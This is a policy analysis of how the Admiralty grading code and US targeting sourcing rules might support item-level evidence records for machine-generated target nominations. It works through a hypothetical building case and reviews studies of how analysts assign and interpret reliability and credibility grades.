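# Intelligence sourcing and reliability standards as a model for evidence records on machine-generated target nominations

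## Target nominations and the rules on their sources

A target nomination is a proposal that armed forces consider a specific person, object or place for attack, which a commander then approves or rejects. Every nomination is based on intelligence, such as an informant's account, a satellite image, an intercepted call or an old database entry. In a machine-generated nomination, software has done part of the work of finding the target, combining the intelligence about it and proposing it. The officer who checks the proposal may see that intelligence only after the software has combined it.

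Intelligence services have their own conventions for tracking such material. The Admiralty code, which NATO members use, grades a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, which the US Director of National Intelligence issues, governs how US agencies cite the sources of their analysis. ICD 203, from the same office, sets standards for the analysis itself, including fixed terms for how likely a judgment is and a separate statement of how sound its basis is. All three were developed for reports that people write for other people to read. The question is whether they can be used to give each machine-generated nomination its own evidence record, which would list every item that supports or contradicts the nomination, with each item's origin, date and grade. The answer depends in part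 on what targeting staffs must already record about their sources. Those requirements cover more than an outsider might expect, but they omit some of what such a record would need most.

### From nomination to approval

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. Under this definition, a building becomes a target because of what somebody does in it, so no single photograph can settle the central claim in most nominations. NATO's joint targeting doctrine uses the word more broadly, and the United States has entered a reservation to it in order to keep the narrower definition.

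The same publication divides targeting into a six-phase cycle, from the commander's objectives to damage assessment. Nominations belong mainly to the second phase, target development and prioritization. The publication also distinguishes deliberate targeting, which schedules action against known targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period.

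The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction in the CJCSI 3370 series, sets out the procedure in eight steps. A command, service or agency first submits a "target development nomination", a request that the joint force build a case on some entity. Staff develop the case and put it through an independent quality check. Candidates that pass go to vetting, then to validation, then onto a target list. Commanders' staffs nominate targets from that list for engagement, a board ranks the nominations and approves the result, and staff keep the entries current for as long as they stay listed. "Nomination" can therefore mean a proposal to start work on a target or a proposal to strike it. Both come before approval of an attack, and this report counts both as target nominations. Months or years can pass between the two, and the evidence gets older in that time.

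In target development, staff turn a name or a location into a documented case. At the basic stage, they establish that the entity is a distinct thing with an identifier, a location and a function. At the intermediate stage, they add what the target does for the adversary, what would follow from its loss, a physical description, a list of critical elements and the sources. At the advanced stage, they add the information needed for an attack, such as aimpoints and an estimate of collateral damage. They record all of this in an electronic target folder, drawing much of it from the Modernized Integrated Database, the national repository for finished intelligence.

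In vetting, the intelligence check, four agencies routinely receive the candidate target: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and mapping) and the National Security Agency (intercepts). Each votes on whether the entity does what the folder claims. An agency can concur, concur with comments, decline to concur (in which case it must give its reasons), or abstain because it has no expertise or reporting on the target. The normal deadline is ten working days, or 48 hours for an expedited request, and a session should cover about twenty candidates. In a sample folder from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the imagery agency concurs but asks staff to relabel an "Unidentified Area" as a "Recreation Area" on a graphic almost four years old, and to add the area to the collateral damage considerations. The agency could make that correction because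 it had the dated graphic.

Validation is a separate decision by operations staff with legal advice. A designated authority, typically a general or admiral, decides whether the candidate serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The candidate is not formally a target until it is validated. Validation happens twice, first for planning and later for engagement, because a target that was valid for planning may be unlawful or unwise to strike on a given day.

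### What a fusion tool changes

The Maven Smart System is the best-known software for this work. Palantir builds it for the US military, and NATO bought it in 2025. It puts satellite imagery, drone video, radar returns and other data on one map, runs image-recognition models on some of the data, and lets staff move a detection through the stages of a targeting workflow. Previously, many people did these tasks on several systems, copying coordinates and reports from one to the next. Fusion, which automatically combines items from several sources into one description or score, saves much of that labour.

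Fusion also changes what the reviewer sees. A person who assembles a case by hand has at least worked with the individual items. A reviewer who opens a fused nomination may find only a marker on a map, a label and perhaps a score, with no indication of how many items support it, how old they are, or whether two of them are the same item in different forms. A tool can be designed to keep links to the underlying items and display them on request, but the label looks just as complete when those links don't exist.

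For example, in a hypothetical case, a fusion tool nominates Building 14 on the claim that it is a militia command post. The claim rests on five items of evidence.

| Item | What it is | What the fused label conceals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An informant's report | How the informant came to know, and the informant's past record |
| R2 | An intercepted call | Who was speaking, and how directly the words bear on the building |
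| R3 | A report from a partner country's intelligence service | It repeats R2, so it adds no second origin |
| R4 | An image classifier's detection of military-type vehicles | It concerns vehicles, and only indirectly the use of the building |
| R5 | An entry in a facility database | The last review of the entry was six years ago |

The five sources came through five different channels but have only four origins. One of these is stale, and one supports a related claim rather than the nomination itself. The building may well be a command post, but the case for it is much weaker than the number of items suggests. A reviewer who knew only that five sources from five channels agreed would have good reason to feel reassured, and would need access to the individual items to discover the problems.

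The ten-day deadline and the limit of about twenty candidates per session exist because, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge, the intelligence agencies have limited capacity to vet. Software that proposes candidates faster than the agencies can vet them will either create a queue or push commanders towards expedited requests. The rules also forbid changes to the target intelligence during a vetting session, so that every agency votes on the same text. A fused score that changes whenever new data arrive can meet this requirement only if someone saves a fixed version of it, together with the items it was based on at that moment.

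### What a target folder must record

The US standards on sources are stricter than their low public profile suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make sourcing one of nine elements that agencies consider in vetting and require staff to source every target folder in accordance with ICD 206. The joint force and the intelligence agencies share a duty to document all the sources used in developing the folder. Staff must also include material with no report number, such as surveillance feeds, full-motion video and tactical-level intelligence, so that the folder holds all the intelligence used and the vetting agencies can review it thoroughly. This requirement applies to each item and is the closest thing in the targeting rules to an evidence record.

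On its face it would cover all five items under Building 14, though R4 is doubtful because an algorithm's detection is not among the examples of unnumbered material. A conscientious officer could comply by filing the image, the detection, or both. A reviewer who received only the image would not know that a model, and possibly no human being, had identified the vehicles, and one who received only the detection would have no image to check it against.

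In the sample folders, a source entry consists of the report's serial number, originator and date, with any classification marking. ICD 206 calls for more, but the sample is the pattern that staff have in front of them. Entries for Building 14 in this format would list R2 and R3 as two reports with different numbers and originators, and would not show that one repeats the other. The entry has no place for a grade. The sources are also listed in a separate remark from the one that describes the target's function, so a reader of the sample cannot tell which report supports which sentence.

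Vetting will sometimes catch the duplication, but it can miss it because agencies vote on the intelligence that they themselves produce. The National Security Agency could truthfully confirm that the intercept R2 is genuine, and another agency that had received R3 from the partner service could truthfully confirm that it holds such a report. Both concurrences would then rest on one telephone call. The voting rules do not make anyone in particular responsible for checking, across the whole set, whether the items are independent of one another.

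The folder does have a confidence field, which records the reliability of, or degree of confidence in, the data in each remark. If an analyst does not select a level by hand, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged", NATO's wording for a credibility rating of 6 in the Admiralty code. This default is cautious and far better than one that assumed truth, but a reader who finds those words cannot tell whether an analyst weighed the evidence and could reach no view or never opened the menu. The same rules avoid this confusion over votes. When an agency fails to reply, staff may not enter the missing vote as an abstention and must brief the validation authority that it was never received. The confidence field also applies to a remark as a whole, so it could hold a judgment on the statement "this building is a command post" but not separate judgments on R1 to R5.

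The Joint Chiefs require detailed records for aimpoints. Each record must give the coordinate, its error at 90 percent confidence, the method of measurement and the source materials, including image identifiers unless release restrictions prevent it. It must also name the analyst who measured the point and the person who checked the measurement, each with a date and time. Nobody may edit the coordinate afterwards, so correcting it means deleting the record and creating a new one under a new identifier. Officers therefore already keep a routine record of lineage, the path from an output back to the items and steps that produced it, when they determine where a weapon should land. The sample folder gives much less support for its identification of the building, only a serial number, an originator and a date. Part of the reason is surely that measurement is easier to document than inference.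 Still, the aimpoint rules answer the objection that targeting staffs could never work with evidence records this detailed.

The rules record contradicting evidence less reliably than supporting evidence. Analysts must document the sources they used to develop the target, but an analyst who reads a report that Building 14 is a clinic and disbelieves it may not count it as a source used. The instruction provides an "Intelligence Gaps" remark for what staff do not know about a target, but vetting does not require it. An agency that holds the contrary report can refuse to concur and explain why. If no agency sees the report, or none connects it with this building, the folder can meet every listed requirement and still be one-sided.

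### Dates and exceptions

Several review schedules apply to targets. For deliberate planning, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to revalidate target graphics every five years unless another rule or operational need requires a shorter interval. In a crisis, staff must revalidate the relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations begin. The Joint Chiefs recommend the same five-year interval for aimpoints. Existing target lists for operation plans should be reviewed at least every three years, and commands must check at least once every 365 days how long potential targets have been in development.

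The currency requirement is the rule that bears most directly on a claim such as the one about Building 14. Each joint force sets its own time limit, counted from the cut-off date of the intelligence, and information from within that period must support the functional characterization of every target on its lists. Once a target exceeds the limit, staff must notify the validation authority that its validity has expired. The target comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. This is a strong rule, and R5 alone would probably fail it under any sensible limit. But the rule applies to the characterization, not to each item. If R1 and R2 are recent, the characterization has current support, and R5 can stay in the folder as a fifth supporting item without anyone having to mark it as six years old.

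The date on a remark can also mislead. Each remark begins with a "date of last information", which the instruction explains as the date on which someone created or revised the remark. If an officer corrects a sentence about Building 14 this morning, working from the entry in R5, the remark will carry today's date even though its information is six years old. A fusion tool that uses the date field to judge freshness would treat the remark as new. To detect the error, a reader or program would have to check the dates in the source entries.

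Some attacks are exempt from many of these rules. Units, troops and equipment whose military role is plain from what they are, and which come under separate production rules, need neither intermediate development nor vetting by the agencies. A building that a militia has taken over would not obviously qualify for this exemption. The vehicles in R4 might, if someone nominated them as targets in their own right, and the classifier's label could then decide whether the ordinary checks apply. Commanders may also forgo vetting, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against it and warn of greater operational risk. In a crisis, forces may engage entities that nobody has vetted or developed to the standards; under the instruction, they are then to keep a list of sensitive entities in the area and check against it. Commanders have most to gain from a fusion tool in such fast-moving operations, so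 machine-generated nominations are likely to be most common where the sourcing rules are weakest.

### The duty to verify and the traceability principle

In addition to the procedural rules, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, legally obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52, an object such as Building 14 is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it,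 so the treaty text does not bind US forces as it binds most of their NATO allies. The US validation step still requires compliance with the law of war.

The duty in Article 57 applies to the target and to the people who decide. It does not require a source for each item, a grade, or a written record, so a commander who verified a target thoroughly and wrote nothing down would have complied. Evidence records matter to this duty because of the word "feasible", since what a reviewer can feasibly verify depends on what the reviewer can see. If opening the items beneath a fused nomination takes a minute, it is hard to argue that checking whether R3 repeats R2 was not feasible. If the tool has discarded the links to those items, the same check may take days, and the argument from urgency becomes stronger. A state that buys the second kind of tool has in effect lowered the standard of verification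 its officers can reach, long before any attack. Article 57 is therefore a good reason to keep item-level records, but it does not specify their format.

The language of NATO's strategy on artificial intelligence, which allied defence ministers adopted in October 2021, comes closer to the subject. One of its six principles of responsible use, "explainability and traceability", says that AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. "Sources" is more naturally read as the data sources of the application than as the intelligence behind each output, because the principle is about applications and the US Defense Department's 2020 principle, which NATO's wording closely resembles, lists "data sources" with methodologies, design procedures and documentation. On that reading, an alliance member could satisfy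 the principle by documenting well how engineers built and tested the classifier behind R4, even if an officer looking at Building 14 could not find the image that triggered the classifier. The principle requires a judgment about the system as a whole, but not a source for each item or a judgment about each target.

### What the public cannot see

The Joint Chiefs marked the most detailed of these texts, the 2016 instruction, "For Official Use Only". It drew public notice when Steven Aftergood (2016) described it as a newly disclosed manual in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*. It appears to be the latest edition publicly available. Later rules may have added a grade to the source entry, or a category for algorithmic detections, without any outsider knowing. Joint forces can also put their own currency limits in operation orders and plan annexes, which are seldom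 public.

Real target folders are harder to obtain because operational target materials are classified as at least Confidential. Outsiders can therefore compare the rules with the sample entries that the Joint Chiefs of Staff published, but not with practice. They also cannot tell from open material how far a user of the Maven Smart System can open a fused detection and see the separate items in it. The public rules require US targeting staffs to list their sources item by item, but leave it almost entirely to the reader of the list to judge how much weight each item deserves and how it relates to the others.

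## Grading a single report with the Admiralty code

The analyst who first evaluates a report gives it an Admiralty grade, such as B2. The grade stays with the report as it passes to people who know nothing else about where it came from.

The code began in British naval intelligence. In 1939 the Director of Naval Intelligence wanted a way to evaluate the many reports from ships, agents and allied services without writing a long caveat on each. This account comes from pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, which draws on Donald McLachlan's 1968 history of the department. Murstad and O'Connor's *Enhance your Cyber Threat Intelligence with the Admiralty System* puts the origin in the early twentieth century but gives no date, so the wartime account is better supported. NATO later wrote the code into its standardization agreements, first STANAG 2022 and then STANAG 2511.

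The Admiralty code now appears in AJP-2.1, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*. One commercial catalogue of standards lists the June 2016 edition as inactive. Another lists STANAG 2191, the agreement by which NATO members adopted the doctrine, as current. A newer edition may therefore exist, possibly with different wording.

### The two scales

The table of grades in the ratification draft of AJP-2.1 has labels but no criteria. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives a criterion for every grade, in wording close to that of the US Army's field manual FM 2-22.3.

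| Letter | Label | Criterion for the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt on one of these points; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubt, but some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt, but some valid information in the past |
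| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |

| Number | Label | Criterion for the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources bear it out, and it fits whatever else analysts know about the matter |
| 2 | Probably true | No independent source bears it out, but it fits what analysts already know |
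| 3 | Possibly true | No independent source bears it out, and it fits only part of what analysts already know |
| 4 | Doubtful | It could be true, but analysts have nothing else on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No source bears it out, and what analysts already know contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The analyst has no grounds for judging it either way |

The letter combines three properties, and a source can have one without the others. An honest villager may not be able to tell a command post from a barracks, and a former officer who can may lie for money. Both could receive a D, although a reader would want to check different things about them. The difference between C and D is also a matter of degree, because both kinds of source have been right before and the criteria set no percentage. In pangearesearch's examples, the C is a records vendor whose data an investigator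 has found wrong in roughly a quarter of cases. The D is a business contact who exaggerates and passes on rumours as first-hand observation, but who once correctly reported a product launch six months in advance.

The number's steps do not measure a single quantity. A report moves from 2 to 1 only if another source confirms it. A 3 means that the report partly agrees with what analysts already know, a 4 means that there is nothing to compare it with, and a 5 means that it contradicts what they know. A report that conflicts with some of the existing information can therefore get a better number than a report that conflicts with none because it describes a place nobody had been watching.

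Editions of the code differ on this point. Under STANAG 2511, a 4 was for information that tended to conflict with the established pattern of a target's behaviour, and a report that offered no basis for comparison received a 6. Under the criteria in the table, the same isolated report would receive a 4 as long as it was possible. If an informant gave the first ever report of militia activity in a quiet street, an analyst using the table would correctly label it "doubtful", while one using STANAG 2511 would correctly label it "truth cannot be judged". A reader or fusion program that took the 4 as mild evidence against the report would be mistaking the grader's choice of edition for evidence about the report's truth.

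The label for a 1 has also changed, from "confirmed by other sources" in STANAG 2511 to "completely credible" in the draft of AJP-2.1. An analyst could at least tell from the older label that a 1 depends on a second source. Someone who has only the newer table could give a 1 to any report that seems beyond doubt.

### How an analyst reaches a grade

The analyst first has to decide who or what the source is, which may be a person, a publication or a method of collection (Hanson, 2015, *The Admiralty Code*). With an intercepted call, the source could be the unit that recorded it or the speaker, and the two may deserve very different letter grades. NATO's table grades the "collection capability", which favours treating the recording unit as the source. On that reading, a B means that the transcript is probably accurate, but the speaker could still be lying.

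To assign the letter, the analyst looks at the source's record. Hanson adds motive and competence. Under competence he includes the witness's closeness to the events, fatigue, limits of sight and hearing, unintended bias, and expertise to interpret what he saw. The record has to be relevant to the topic. Murstad and O'Connor warn that an A on one topic does not carry over to another, so an informant's excellent record on smuggling routes does not justify an A on militia headquarters.

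To choose the number, the analyst ignores the letter and compares the report's content with other information. If another report appears to confirm it, the analyst must find out whether that report is independent before assigning the number. NATO requires that neither half of the grade influence the other.

One might object that this last rule throws evidence away, since a source's record plainly bears on whether its latest report is true. The objection is right if the number stands for the overall probability that the information is true, which is how labels such as "probably true" read. It fails if the number stands for what the criteria describe, namely the support that the information has from elsewhere. On that reading the letter and the number record different evidence, and mixing them would count the source's record twice. The rule also preserves combinations that a reader needs to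 see. Hanson treats a B5, a very surprising claim from a normally reliable source, as a reason to keep an open mind until more information arrives. With an E2, a plausible claim from a source known to be untrustworthy, he would look closely at why the source is talking. An analyst who blended the two halves would give both reports something near the middle of the scale. (Whether analysts can keep the halves apart in practice is a matter for experiment.)

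In R1, the informant told his handler that militia leaders meet in Building 14. Suppose staff checked six of his earlier reports and four proved right. He has provided some valid information, but real doubt remains, so the letter is C. Earlier reporting agrees with R1 in placing the militia in the district, but nothing else mentions this building, so the number is 3 and the grade is C3.

That 3 depends on what counts as "the subject". If the subject is the militia's presence in the district, R1 agrees with some other information. If it is the use of Building 14, there is no other information, and a strict grader would enter a 4. The code has no rule for choosing between the two. An evidence record could remove the ambiguity by including the graded proposition next to the number.

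In R2, the intercepted call, one man tells another to bring supplies to the commander's house by the water tower. The interception unit usually transcribes calls correctly but has occasionally misidentified a speaker, so the unit gets a B. The description fits Building 14, and the call is consistent with R1 and the earlier reporting, so the call gets a 2 and the full grade is B2.

Neither item is rated 1, even though the informant and the caller are independent sources, because the two reports are consistent but neither confirms the specific details in the other. R1 names the building but mentions only meetings, while R2 mentions a commander but doesn't name the building. A more generous analyst might call this confirmation and raise both items to 1. The criteria don't specify how closely two reports must match or how reliable the confirming source must be. Read literally, they would let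 any independent source confirm a report, even one rated E.

NATO acknowledges in a footnote to the procedure that a formal rating is not always necessary, and asks analysts who omit it to go through the evaluation mentally. That may be enough for an analyst who will write the assessment personally, but a fusion tool, or the officer who later reviews the nomination, can use the grade only if it is written down.

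### A confirmation that was a copy

R3 comes from a partner country's intelligence service with a good record, so the analyst grades the source B. Like R2, it places a militia commander in a house by the water tower. The analyst takes the agreement between the two services as confirmation and enters B1.

The partner, however, had based its report on the same telephone call. R3 now has a better grade than R2 but contains no new information. If the analyst then counts R3 as confirmation of R2, R2 also becomes a B1, even though both reports rest on a single call. The number for R3 should be no better than the number for R2, so B2 is the highest defensible grade, and the entry should state that R3 derives from R2. Without that statement, a reader could mistake even a correctly graded R3 for a second piece of evidence, because a grade describes one item and cannot show how it relates to another.

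STANAG 2511 guarded against this mistake. An analyst could give a 1 only if it was certain that the information came from a different source than the information already held. Without that certainty, the best possible rating was a 2, and only if earlier reports had made the information likely enough. Some modern explanations are looser. The one from pangearesearch requires confirmation from "a separate collection path or reporting chain", and R3 would pass that test because it came through a separate reporting chain. The analyst needs to know where the information started, and the route it took may not reveal that.

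A partner that wants to protect its source may decline to say where its report came from. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) addresses a similar problem in warnings about cyberattacks, which organisations receive, repeat and pass on. It recommends that every report indicate whether it is the first report of an incident or derives from an earlier one. A partner service could often do this without naming anybody, and the marking would have shown that R3 was derivative if the partner had rewritten a transcript of R2. It would not have helped if the partner had itself intercepted the call, because each service would then have truthfully marked its report as original. To catch that case, somebody has to compare the time of the call, the numbers and the wording in the two reports.

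### Unknown sources and unknown information

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a grade, although they come last in their columns and look like the worst grades. *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an encyclopedia article, reproduces the US Army's wording that an F source "may or may not be reliable". Hanson describes F6 evidence as "not yet on the scale". Unlike an E source, which has a bad record, an F source may be a first-time informant who is telling the truth.

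Every new source therefore starts at F, which makes the letter a coarse measure of reliability. pangearesearch points out that on social media, a long-established account with a verified identity and an anonymous account created that morning both receive an F, although an analyst would hardly trust them equally.

It is dangerous to let software sort reports by the order of the symbols, because a program that converts A to F into 1 to 6 will rank an unknown source below a proven liar. A cut-off has a similar effect. Murstad and O'Connor suggest that security teams could automatically escalate anything graded B2 or higher, though they concede that this requires a high level of trust. That is reasonable for malware alerts. In targeting, however, suppose a woman who has never spoken to the intelligence services reports that Building 14 is a clinic. Her report would probably start as F6, and a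 B2 cut-off would remove it along with the fabrications. Reports that ought to delay an attack will often come from people with no record, since those who know a building as a clinic are seldom established informants.

The symbol 6 is also ambiguous. Murstad and O'Connor apply it both to claims that an analyst cannot verify and to those that nobody has assessed yet. The US target folder has the same ambiguity because its confidence field defaults to "Truth Cannot Be Judged". If ungraded claims were left blank instead, a 6 would mean that an analyst had assessed the claim and concluded that its truth could not be judged.

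### What the two characters leave out

A grade does not show how old a report is or how precise it is. A report that an analyst correctly graded B2 six years ago still carries a B2 today, even if the militia has since moved. R1 could still have earned a C3 if its informant had pointed to a city block instead of one building, and the difference would matter a great deal to anyone choosing an aimpoint.

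The table also has no place to record the source's access to the information, a stranger omission because NATO expressly asks the analyst to consider it. R1's informant may have watched the leaders arrive, or he may have heard about the meetings from a cousin. He gets a C either way, because the letter reflects his whole record and not how he learned about these meetings.

Deception is harder to deal with, because a planted report can get a good number. NATO describes intelligence services as a primary target for hostile deception. A competent deceiver plants information that fits what the other side already believes, and information that fits gets a 2. If the militia knew that its calls were being recorded, it could stage R2 to draw an attack onto the wrong house. If it also sent an informant with a matching story, the report could even get a 1, because the two sources would appear independent.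 Motive affects only the letter, where Hanson includes it, and a reader who sees a C cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the informant's motives or his eyesight.

The grade also does not show which part of a claim the item supports. The nomination of Building 14 contains three claims: a militia uses the building, it uses it for command, and it does so now. R1 and R2 concern command, while vehicles in the yard, as in R4, would be evidence of use but only weak evidence of command. A second image could raise the grade for the vehicle detection to 1 while adding almost no support for the claim about a command post. If the nomination displays that 1 next to "command post", the reader will probably think it grades that claim.

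### Credibility on a given day

The letter changes slowly because it summarises a source's record, as when a few more errors turn a B into a C. A single new report can change the number quickly, because the number depends on what else analysts knew when they assigned it.

R1 received its 3 before R2 arrived. Once analysts had R2, the intercepted call, R1 agreed with more of the available information, and someone grading it afresh could justify C2, although nothing about the informant had changed. Later information can also weaken a grade. If staff discover a second water tower across the district, R2 no longer points clearly to Building 14, and any number that relied on agreement with R2 needs to be reviewed. Unless the record shows which numbers those are, staff would have to regrade everything or leave the errors in place.

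Hanson illustrates the code with the loss of the Australian cruiser HMAS Sydney, which shows how long a credibility rating can mislead. The ship disappeared in November 1941 with her entire crew. The only witnesses were survivors of the Kormoran, a disguised German raider, who told interrogators that they had surprised the cruiser at about 1,000 yards and had last seen her burning on the horizon. Some of them faced the threat of a war crimes charge, which gave them a motive to lie, and Hanson suggests that an investigator might have rated them D or E. Much of their account was plausible but could not be checked, and would have earned no better than a 3. Two of their claims would have rated very low. One was that an experienced captain had ignored his navy's procedure and come within torpedo range of a suspicious ship. The other was that the cruiser had sunk without a single survivor even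 though she had not exploded.

Those ratings were reasonable on the evidence of the time. But because the German account had low credibility, searchers for decades looked for the wrecks far from the position the raider's captain had given, the one place where they could have tested the account. In 2008 a search that relied on the German evidence found both ships, with damage that matched the sailors' descriptions.

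An evidence record can guard against this if each number carries its date and a list of the items the analyst compared. R1's entry would be C3, assigned before R2 arrived and based on earlier reporting about the district. A program could then flag R1 for review when R2 arrived, or when someone later withdrew R2, without having to choose the new number.

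## How consistently people assign and read the grades

NATO tells analysts to choose the letter and the number independently. Since the 1960s psychologists, mostly with defence funding, have studied whether analysts do this and whether readers understand the grades as the analysts intended. An officer who grades carelessly may still read other people's grades carefully, so a test of one ability is weak evidence about the other.

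### Grades in the field and in the classroom

The main evidence on how consistently people assign grades comes from a US Army field exercise. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) examines the messages that two divisions filed over seven days. Most of the intelligence messages were spot reports, which are brief accounts of something a unit has just observed. Nearly all of the spot reports came from troops in contact with the enemy or from long-range patrols. Icard gives the distribution of the 695 ratings that Baker et al. analysed.

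| Relation between letter and number | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same position on both scales (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6) | 608 | 87% |
| B2 alone (included in the row above) | 518 | 75% |
| Letter better than number | 75 | 11% |
| Number better than letter | 12 | 2% |

Icard counts 21 of the 36 possible grades as unused, although he lists 22. The list includes A5, E1, and the two combinations that Hanson thought should make a reader stop and think, B5 and E2. A two-part grade is most useful when its parts conflict, but officers in this exercise seldom gave such grades.

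Some of this pattern may reflect accurate grading. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969) notes that exercise scripts rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages, so officers had few occasions to write B5. An army's own patrols are probably usually reliable, and most of what they report is probably true. The distribution of grades alone cannot show whether officers chose B2 after weighing each report or wrote it out of habit.

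Other evidence from the exercise points towards habit. Officers who had no standard form and wrote their reports on plain paper left the ratings off. Fewer than half of all the reports had any ratings (Samet, 1975, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*). The Army was then developing a computer network, the Tactical Operations System, which rejected messages unless they included both ratings. An officer in a hurry would have had to enter ratings to get a report accepted, and B2 was the obvious choice.

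A classroom study by Baker and Mace gives a better idea of how often graders are wrong, because an instructor had set the correct grades beforehand. When officers on an intelligence course rated reports, their letters differed from the instructor's about 15 percent of the time and their numbers about 49 percent. (Icard attributes these figures to the 1968 exercise. Samet, whose institute produced both studies, attributes them to the course, which is more likely because a field exercise would not normally have an instructor's solution.) The gap between the error rates is plausible because the kind of source often determines the letter, while choosing the number requires comparing the report with everything else known on the subject.

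The researchers tried to help graders with flow charts that used yes-or-no questions to reach a rating. One chart followed the Army's field manual and another used suggestions from instructors at the intelligence school in Oberammergau. Neither made grading faster or more accurate. Ringel and colleagues concluded that an intelligence officer in the field had no time for the scheme, even with every step laid out.

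Graders may also use the source's letter as a cue when they choose the number, but they do not use the number as a cue for the letter, according to a later summary of *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978). A report from a B source would then get a 2 unless something in the report made the grader reconsider, and the 2 would add nothing to the B. Of the 37 officers Samet questioned, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

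### What 37 captains took the grades to mean

Samet mainly studied how officers read grades that somebody else had assigned. His 37 participants were Army captains near the end of the career course for intelligence officers, and 21 of them had used the scales before. He tested them twice, two weeks apart. He had excluded another 12 officers for incoherent answers, so his results probably overstate how well the average reader does. Even so, the captains scored only 64 percent on a quiz that asked them to fill in missing words in the labels of the two scales. Samet called the number in a grade "accuracy", the Army's term at the time for what NATO now calls credibility.

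In one task the captains learned that the enemy would attack one of two camps. They saw one report for each camp, and the reports differed only in their grades. In each of 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other the better number, such as A3 against C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

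In another task, the captains estimated the probability that a reported event would happen, given the report's grade. The averages were 96 percent for A1, 81 for B2, 60 for C3, 32 for D4 and 14 for E5. A change from 1 to 5 lowered the estimate by 61 percentage points on average, and a change from A to E by 28, so one step in the number had about the same effect as two steps in the letter. E1 averaged 75 percent and A5 averaged 38. The captains also rated each letter and each number separately. When Samet used these ratings to predict the estimates for whole grades, the number accounted for about three-quarters of the explained variation and had the greater influence for 33 of the 37 captains.

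These results make the classroom errors more serious, because officers on the course erred most often on the number, which Samet's captains relied on most.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, and Samet cites a 1967 study by Meeland and Rhyne in which collectors, analysts and users of intelligence also gave the grades very similar relative weights. The captains agreed much less about the probability each grade implied. Their estimates ran from 40 to 80 percent for both "possibly true" and "fairly reliable". R1, the informant's report about Building 14, is graded C3 (fairly reliable, possibly true). Some captains would have taken either half of that grade to mean that the report was more likely false than true, and others to mean that it had an 80 percent chance of being true.

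Samet judged individual captains fairly consistent because their answers changed little over the two weeks. But according to a later account of his data, a captain's choice between two grades did not match the probabilities he had assigned them in about a third of cases. He had either given both grades the same probability or given a higher one to the grade he rejected. Both findings can be true because a person can answer the same question the same way twice and still value a grade differently when asked in a different way.

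Samet also showed the captains one half of a grade and asked them to guess the other. Ten of them gave all six possibilities equal chances, as the field manual's rule of independence seemed to imply. The other 27 expected the halves to match and thought, for example, that a report from a C source was most likely graded 3. Readers therefore expect much the same match between the halves that graders appear to expect when they assign them.

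### A5 against E1

Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) returned to the question with working intelligence analysts, who judged how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate and later judged some of the grades again. They found no evidence that analysts gave the number more weight than the letter. Analysts' repeated judgements were more consistent for matched grades, such as A1 and E5, than for badly mismatched ones, such as A5 and E1. The two experiments had only 57 participants between them, too few for this second finding to count seriously against the code. If it held in a larger sample, it would be a serious problem, because analysts would be least consistent on the grades that need two characters.

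In 2025 researchers published two larger experiments. The first had 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and 62 percent of them said they were familiar with the scales. The second had 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades, one at a time and with no message attached. For each grade, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question except the one on trustworthiness twice.

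Both halves of the grade had large, roughly equal effects. Comparing A5 with E1 shows how their relative effect varied with the readers and the question.

| Readers | Probability or accuracy | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 37 US Army captains | E1 far higher | Not asked |
| 74 analysts | E1 slightly higher | A5 higher |
| 175 members of the public | No significant difference | A5 higher |

The analysts' slight preference for E1 on accuracy did not extend to less extreme pairs, such as A3 and C1. Samet's captains may have relied more on the number because they were judging a concrete report, of an attack on a camp, while the later participants had only the grade. The captains also saw the older label for a 1, which meant that other sources had confirmed the report. This gave them a specific reason to believe even a known liar.

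The word "trustworthy" led readers to give more weight to the letter, even though the question was about the information and not its source. A reviewer could therefore rank the same two items differently depending on whether the question on the screen is about trustworthiness or likely accuracy. Asking about accuracy is probably better, because in both experiments the accuracy people assigned to a grade predicted how willing they were to use the information, for every grade tested.

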